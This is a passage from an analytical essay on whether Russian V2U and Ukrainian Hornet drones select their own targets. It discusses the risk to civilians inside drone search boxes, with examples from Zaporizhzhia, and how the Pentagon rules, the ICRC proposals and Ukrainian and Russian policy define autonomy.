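Many people have concluded from the V2U's missing modem that the drone selects its own targets. The mission file would be better evidence. If a recovered V2U held the coordinates of one building, its image recognition might only correct the last few metres of flight. If the file held the corners of a polygon and a list of object types, the V2U would be a search-box drone in the full sense. Ukrainian investigators may be able to settle this for some drones, since the computers in Zaporizhzhia were unencrypted.

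The Hornet's classification depends on whether its crew has a picture, which could vary from one sortie to the next. A relay aircraft might provide the picture on one sortie, and jamming might block it on another. If the Hornet's users meant it to work both with and without the picture, the Pentagon's rules would require the senior review.

The Hornet's targets also include supply trucks, which fall outside the ICRC's proposed limit on target types and may look a lot like civilian trucks. Janes says that the Hornet's developers trained it on thousands of hours of footage of Russian military equipment. That should help it recognise tanks and rocket launchers, but it helps less with ordinary trucks that the army has borrowed. Civilians in occupied territory can also use the same roads as army trucks.

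### Whether only soldiers are left in the box

The outcome Kokhanovskyy describes, "everything will be dead," is acceptable only if everyone in the area is an enemy soldier. Some people assume this about the front in general, which makes a search box there seem no more worrying than one over open sea.

It may be true of some places. Chasiv Yar was under heavy attack, and the warehouses at Borysivka stood empty until the Russians moved in. But "near the front" includes much more than the strip where infantry face each other. The V2U can fly 40 to 60 km, a petrol-powered version more than 100 km, and the Hornet further still, so a search box within their range may contain a whole city.

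Civilians still live in Zaporizhzhia, where they study, buy petrol and shelter beside apartment buildings. The city's defences include about 240 miles of anti-drone netting, according to Tom's Hardware, which would make little sense if civilians had left. The OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists injuries from V2U attacks on a market. The entry is an automated digest of news stories, so it is poor evidence of how the drones chose their targets, but it does suggest that a market was within their reach. CSIS's account of the seven V2Us also mentions civilians gathered near vehicles.

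VTC News says that drones under full human control still cause most of the casualties in this war. Most reports of civilians hit by drones are therefore evidence that civilians are present, not that searching software hit them. They also give reason not to assume that a pilot's choice protects civilians, since a pilot can aim at a gas station too.

Even a few civilians matter if the target profile doesn't distinguish them from soldiers. Suppose an area holds 20 soldiers and one villager who refused to leave, and ten drones each hit a different person at random. The villager has a 10 in 21 chance of being hit, about 48 percent. Real soldiers take cover and real drones miss, so the figure is only an illustration. But a drone whose target profile amounts to "person" has no way to avoid the villager except by chance. The ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people would also apply to it,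 however small the search box.

Distance adds another risk. One of UNN's experts warned that a drone that flies 200 km on its own may suffer a system error on the way and threaten civilians or friendly troops. The Hornet's reported range of over 100 miles (160 km) is close to that. An operator who carefully checked the box would also need to know what the drone might do if it ended up outside it.

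People on the ground also change the scene to defend themselves. In Zaporizhzhia, they have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. This may save the tanks, but a drone that is free to keep searching could move on to another match, and whoever launched it would find it harder to predict which one.

### What rules Ukraine and Russia have

The Pentagon's directive binds only the US armed forces, not Ukraine or Russia, so calling a V2U "autonomous" under it has no legal effect in Russia. Both countries must, however, follow Additional Protocol I.

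According to CSIS, Ukraine's laws and policies don't formally define autonomy or autonomous weapons. Its military often uses "autonomous systems" to mean any uncrewed system, or one with basic help in navigation or targeting, which makes Ukrainian statements about autonomy hard to interpret. In July 2025, RBC-Ukraine's *AI will remove drone operators from battlefield* quoted Fedorov as calling autonomy "the next stage of warfare", but he was also describing a goal of letting an operator control a drone from any city in the country, in which case a person would still select the target.

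The commander who said that people pick his unit's targets also cited Ukraine's commitment to humanitarian law, but that law doesn't settle who has to pick targets.

CSIS found that Russia deliberately regulates AI lightly, while central control over how the state deploys it is growing. A draft Russian drone strategy would create a national certification scheme for uncrewed aircraft, including autonomous ones with AI. The scheme could certify that a drone meets a technical standard without requiring a person to select what it hits.

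In both countries, then, unit orders and mission files probably show who selects the target in practice. A Ukrainian commander who calls his drones semi-autonomous may mean the same thing the Pentagon does, but there is no Ukrainian definition to check his usage against.
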